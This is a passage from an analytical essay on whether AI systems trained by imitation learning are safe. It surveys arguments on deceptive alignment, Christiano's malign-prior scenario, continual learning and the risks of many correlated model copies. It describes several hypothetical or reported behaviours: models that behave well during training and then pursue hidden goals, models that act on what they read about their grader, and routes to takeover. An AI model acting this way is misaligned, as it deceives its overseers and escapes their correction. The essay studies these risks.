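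To see when this reply works, suppose it takes 10 bits to describe the limit on how far ahead the person plans. A Bayesian learner then starts with 1,024 times as much weight on an unlimited planner as on a limited one. That advantage halves with each recorded decision that is half as probable under the unlimited planner, so ten such decisions cancel it. People reveal how far ahead they plan whenever they put off a chore or save for retirement, so ordinary text probably contains far more than ten of these decisions.

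Cohen and Hutter therefore have the stronger argument as long as the two planners differ in everyday decisions. Krueger's worry remains if the planners differ only when given an opportunity that no demonstrator had, such as control of thousands of computers. In that case, the records can't be used to distinguish the planners, just as they can't be used to predict what a model would do with a folder that has no backup.

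### A predictor more capable than the people it predicts

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Someone listing products of two primes might pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write down 8,633 followed by the two factors. A model predicting the list is given 8,633 first and has to find the factors itself, which no human could do if the primes were large enough. Similarly, people spend hours on texts that a model has to predict one token at a time, and scientific papers report results that their authors could not have foreseen. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows exactly which mistakes you will make and can play you perfectly without being prone to them herself.

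An imitator may therefore be able to work out things that its human demonstrators can't. An exact imitator of the lists would factor any product a user typed in. The demonstrators knew the factors before they wrote the lists, so the imitator would be no better than they are at writing them, but it would be far better at factoring.

Yudkowsky adds that a system trained on a task harder than being human probably won't think the way humans do. Commenters objected that the essay describes what the training task rewards, not what training produces. One pointed out that the task of being human also rewards intelligence beyond the human level, since smarter people do better at it.

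Cohen and Hutter respond to two related arguments that Yudkowsky made elsewhere. One, from 2008, is that a good predictor has to choose what to think about, that these choices serve the goal of accurate prediction, and that control over humanity would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that the part of the system that makes these choices has data only on how they affect the computation in progress. The simplest account of their effects ends when the prediction is output. An account that includes effects on the outside world needs an extra component that the data doesn't support.

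The other argument, from 2023, is that a model that can simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Its critics accept this but point out that a plan inside the model is only a set of values in a computer's memory. If the plan includes sending emails, something still has to send them, and the argument doesn't explain why a faithful imitator would do so when the person it imitates wouldn't.

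The reply about effects is strongest for a model that learns only from recordings. But an agent that runs code or browses the web observes the effects of its earlier outputs, so its experience supports an account that includes the outside world.

The researcher Cole Wyeth wants to build AI by imitating particular people, but he accepts the argument about the actress. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, his essay, proposes a way around it. If the available information makes a person's next action nearly certain, predicting the action is no harder than simulating the person, and the actress loses her advantage. Wyeth would therefore give the imitator recordings of the person's brain activity, at first so recent that they almost reveal the next action, and then gradually older. He would also start from an untrained network, so that a failed attempt would probably not be much smarter than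 the person. The proposal is a sketch of a research program, and Wyeth suspects that imitation with very large networks is not safe by default.

Yudkowsky's argument refutes the idea that imitating humans keeps a system's abilities at the human level. It doesn't show that such a system would have aims of its own, but if it did, the consequences could be greater because its abilities could exceed those of humans.

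Cohen and Hutter also respond to an argument they draw from a story by the writer Gwern Branwen. An imitator might come to treat its own recent actions as part of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue them as that story would go. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author's story would contain no working plan. This reply assumes that human ignorance limits what the imitator can do, which is doubtful for a model that can connect facts no single person knows. It also doesn't rule out harms that people do know how to cause, and language models fine-tuned on insecure code have already behaved maliciously in conversations unrelated to code.

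### Good behavior that lasts only through training

The next argument concerns what is usually called deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter trace the argument to a 2019 paper on learned optimization by Hubinger and colleagues. Training might produce a model with an internal agent that has its own goal and understands that training will change it whenever it departs from human behavior. The agent would therefore imitate humans well until training ended, then pursue its goal. The model would fit the demonstrations as well as an honest imitator does, so the training loss couldn't be used to distinguish them.

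According to Cohen and Hutter, the 2019 paper argues only that this could happen, and its examples involve reinforcement learning. Because Hubinger believes the argument applies to any kind of machine learning, Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitation and give two reasons to doubt it.

One reason is that the agent would have to believe that it is part of a program on a computer, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that later outputs will affect the world. An imitator trained on recordings never observes any of this, and its experience is consistent with its world ending after each prediction.

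The other reason is that the agent would add nothing useful during training. The model must contain some part that works out what a human would do, and the agent would only approve that part's answer every time, which a fixed "yes" would do just as well. Training should therefore replace the agent with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. Even if the agent shares parameters with the imitating part, its separate abilities should fade. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to recognize both pictures and music, then gets worse at music when it trains only on pictures.

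The argument about knowledge is weak for language models, because they can learn how developers train and deploy such models from the many descriptions in their training text. In the experiment on OpenAI's o3, documents about a grader were enough to change the model's behavior, which shows that a model can act on facts about its training that it has only read. Since o3 had also been through reinforcement learning, though, the experiment doesn't show that an imitator would use such knowledge to deceive anyone.

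The argument about redundancy is stronger, though it leaves open how fast an unneeded agent would disappear. If the agent approves every correct answer, it adds no error, so training may put little pressure on its parameters. Cohen and Hutter say their argument is not decisive because it depends on the network's design. They have shown that deceptive alignment isn't the natural outcome of imitation, but ruling it out would require looking inside trained imitators, because deceptive and non-deceptive ones would behave the same during training.

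### Hostile hypotheses inside the predictor

Paul Christiano's 2016 argument is about an idealized predictor that, like the imitator in the theorem on KL penalties, considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. The later essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* restates the argument.

Some of these programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in them. Such beings might guess that someone is using their universe to make predictions. They could then broadcast sequences that match human behavior on Earth, so that the predictor gives more weight to their program. Later they could insert a few well-timed errors that lead people to build an AI that serves the beings' interests.

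Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings are an unnecessary complication. The beings must choose what to broadcast from some collection of important and exploitable worlds. A program that samples from that collection directly makes the same predictions without simulating any beings, so it should be shorter and get more weight, and it would lack the beings' motive for inserting errors.

In an earlier online discussion with Christiano, Cohen estimated the program with the beings at about 96 bits and the direct program at about 30, not counting what both need. He then lowered the first figure to 81, which would give the direct program about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much weight. But his ranges for the individual steps were so wide that the direct program could be the longer one. Christiano thought it implausible that the direct program was simpler. He expected the beings to be able to control some signal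 that is easier to describe than "a prediction worth influencing". His main doubt was whether any such beings would want to do this.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth explains that he used to side with the skeptics. He thought that if a sound predictor gives weight to such beings, people should too, and their influence isn't really an attack. He has since changed his mind somewhat, so the theoretical question remains open. It has the least bearing on practice, though, because no real network searches through all programs or has the computing power to simulate a civilization. Christiano claims only that the argument might apply to the advanced systems people will build. The help-asking imitator would also offer some protection. If the true model of the demonstrator were among its top candidates, the imitator would ask for help when a hostile candidate departed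 from that model.

### A faster copy of a careful person

Wyeth thinks a safe imitator could do much more than one person could; otherwise, it would be of limited use. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he first considers scanning someone's brain to make a working digital copy. The copy would have the person's values and judgment, and it would think faster on faster computers. At 100 times human speed, it would do a century's work in a year. Wyeth sees imitation learning as a gradual way to make such a copy without the scan, and he would use the copies to research how to make more powerful AI safe.

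He thinks a developer who trains a huge model on text and then on rewards would almost certainly get a more capable system than this method would produce with the same computing power, and he guesses that the gap would widen with scale. The copies would then help only if people held back the more dangerous systems, or if the copies found a safe way to improve themselves.

Running at high speed also puts the copy in situations the demonstrations don't cover. No demonstrator has spent a century working at a desk, so there is no record of how one would behave by the end. Wyeth himself expects a copy to drift away from the original person over time unless someone takes measures to prevent it. He is confident that a typical copy would care at least somewhat about the original's survival, but he offers this as a judgment about people, not a proof.

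### Learning that a fixed model cannot copy

A person who works on a problem for years keeps learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. It notes that most current AI systems lack this ability by default. For example, a language model remembers nothing of one conversation in the next.

The researcher Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that an imitator with fixed weights can't acquire this ability by copying people who have it. He gives the example of a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error. Suppose an imitator trains on a record of the program's first million steps, from random to skilled play, and its weights are then frozen. The original program would keep improving over the next 10 million steps and find strategies it had never tried. Byrnes expects the imitator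 to match roughly the best play in the record, but not to keep improving.

An ideal imitator that considered every program could imitate a learning program, because one of the programs it considered would be the original. A real network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the program's weights, using only its temporary activations. Byrnes thinks this is possible for a few steps of learning but hopeless for millions. By the same reasoning, a language model can imitate someone who has just studied a familiar subject for a month, but not someone who spends years creating a new one. If he is right, imitation has a ceiling even when it matches the demonstrators closely, because the imitator stops learning where the demonstrations end.

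The obvious remedy is to let the weights keep changing during use, but Byrnes objects that the safety argument then no longer applies. For example, an agent that learned Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind to them if it went on learning with the game's score as its reward. Whatever drives the new learning can override what the agent copied, and the original demonstrations don't limit how far this goes.

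Wyeth accepts that current imitators don't learn well enough over long periods, and that learning from a different objective could undermine safety. He proposes keeping imitation as the only objective and applying it to the learning process too. The system would change its own weights as it worked, and training would reward changes that made it behave as a person would after the same experience. An imitator of a scientist would then learn from a failed experiment because the scientist would.

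Byrnes tested this idea with a question about AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess and other board games. He asked whether a network trained on records of AlphaZero's progress up to a rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, could continue that progress to 3,500 by itself, with no further changes to its weights. Byrnes and Wyeth agreed that this would fail with current methods. Wyeth thought that a future imitator could do it if it could also play about as many practice games as AlphaZero needed. Byrnes doubted it, for the same reason he doubted that an imitator could extend a century of human scientific progress.

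They came closer to agreement on a narrower version, in which a developer could write down a family of learning methods that included the human one. Byrnes accepted that imitation could then, in principle, pick out the right member. He asked why anyone would need a more elaborate plan, since a million copies of one person at 100 times human speed could work on AI safety right away. Wyeth replied that nobody knows what a faithful copy of a person should do after 1,000 years of experience, which a copy at that speed would reach in ten years. Running many copies for shorter periods would be safer, but he thought they would be much less capable than other kinds of AI.

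The evidence so far is thin. A clear test would train an imitator on records that end well before a learner reaches its best performance, then check whether the imitator beats everything in the records. Byrnes read three papers on networks that imitate learning programs and found no such result. One of his readers reported that a small network trained to imitate 50 steps of a standard method for choosing among slot machines kept learning correctly up to step 100. That result may not extend to imitating a scientist, because the slot machine method is a short formula and nobody can write down how a scientist learns.

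### Notes and long contexts

Many of Byrnes's critics replied that a language model doesn't need to change its weights, because it can write notes and read them later. In response, Byrnes imagines a model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context, the text it can read while it works. The concepts in the books build on each other, so the model would have to work through several layers of new ideas before it could use one sentence. It would have to do this again for every token it produced, with the same weights, and its own notes would be just as hard to read as the textbooks. A student would change as she read the books, until the sentences became easy.

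The disagreement depends partly on how much reasoning a model can do in sequence. A transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers, and information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the tokens the model writes. If a model has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens of notes, it can carry out up to a million layers of processing in sequence instead of 100. But if its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each token passes on at most 15.6 bits, so the notes hold at most about 20 kilobytes. Training, by contrast, can change every weight in a model, and a billion 16-bit weights take up 2 gigabytes.

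These figures show that notes can carry only a little information, but not that it is too little. Twenty kilobytes is enough for a textbook chapter, and a good explanation can make a hard idea usable. One critic suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to look for a better explanation when it fails to understand. That might work, but then a reward would be shaping how the model learns, and Byrnes's objection about safety would apply again.

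Another option is to turn a document directly into changes in a model's weights. The company Sakana AI published a method for this in February 2026 that trains one network to write small updates for another. Byrnes doesn't count this as open-ended learning. The aim that the first network learns is important for safety. An update that makes the model more like a person who has read the document would fit Wyeth's proposal, but one that raises a score would not.

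Byrnes supported his view by observing that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks in mathematics and fell back on familiar ideas in highly original work. The mathematical results of 2026 contradict any broad claim that language models can't do original work. They don't contradict the narrower claim about imitation, because the models that produced them had also learned from rewards. The proofs also answered questions that people had already posed, in a language the models had learned in training. Byrnes's experiment would require a model to master a whole field missing from its training text, and he knew of nobody who had tried it.

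The safest kind of imitator in this debate, one with fixed weights and no reward, also has the clearest limits. If it keeps learning, developers have to show that the new learning keeps its behavior human. Even if they succeed, its behavior will change as a person's would, which could be for the worse.

### A billion conversations

An imitator that is always at least as safe as a person may still do more harm, because it can act far more often. Suppose someone causes a certain serious harm once in a million conversations. If they have ten conversations a day for 50 years, they have a 17% chance of ever causing it. Most people would accept that risk in a doctor or a teacher. An imitator with the same rate would cause, on average, 1,000 such harms in a billion conversations.

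If each of those conversations replaced one with a human, the total harm would stay the same. But AI conversations are cheap, and many of them would not otherwise have taken place. Society can accept only a certain total amount of harm, so the acceptable rate falls as the number of conversations rises. To expect at most one harm in a billion conversations, developers would need a system 1,000 times safer than the person. Matching human demonstrations doesn't aim for such a rate. The rate would also be hard to verify, since showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials without any harm.

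The total also doesn't show how the harms are distributed. If a billion people each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, they would cause between about 940 and 1,060 harms 95% of the time. A model that has a billion conversations a day could have the same average rate but cause harm only when a false rumor about a bank is circulating, say on one day in 1,000. If it wrongly tells one user in 1,000 on that day to withdraw their money, a million people get the same bad advice. That could bring down a sound bank, while 1,000 pieces of bad advice a day about different banks would not.

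An exact imitator of a varied population would have this problem no more than the population does. It would give each answer as often as people do in the same circumstances, so a rumor would mislead it only as often as it misleads them. The extra risk comes from how real systems differ from this ideal. They may share an error from training, run at a low temperature that turns a common human mistake into a universal one, or copy a single person, whose blind spots then appear in every conversation. Wyeth would copy more than ten people so that the others could restrain anyone who turned out to be dangerous. This would help against one bad choice of person, but not against a flaw that the copying process introduces into every copy.

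Replacing people with equally reliable imitators could make an institution much less safe, because human institutions rely on differences between people. Suppose a company requires two employees to approve each payment, and each misses one in 1,000 cases of a certain kind of fraud. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same case one time in a million. If two copies of one model replace them, each with the same error rate as the employees, and the second copy repeats the first one's mistake half the time, both miss one case in 2,000, which is 500 times as many.

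Attackers can also take advantage of a model's copies. A bank clerk may remember a swindler's failed attempt, but a model without memory treats each attempt as the first. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million automated attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then send the successful message to every other copy. A failure rate measured in ordinary conversations is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to messages that someone has selected because they work.

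The same considerations apply to Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction. No human has taken total control of humanity, but none has had a million fast copies of themselves to work with. People who seek power need others to cooperate, and those others can refuse. This has probably prevented some harms that good character would not have. A large group of copies might agree with one another too easily for that check to work.

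Copies of an imitator have one advantage over people, which is that developers can correct them all at once. If a thousand copies would each cause one harm and developers notice the flaw after ten, they can prevent the other 990, whereas a thousand different people would each have to learn the lesson. Correction works when the harms are visible and limited, but not when the first one is irreversible.
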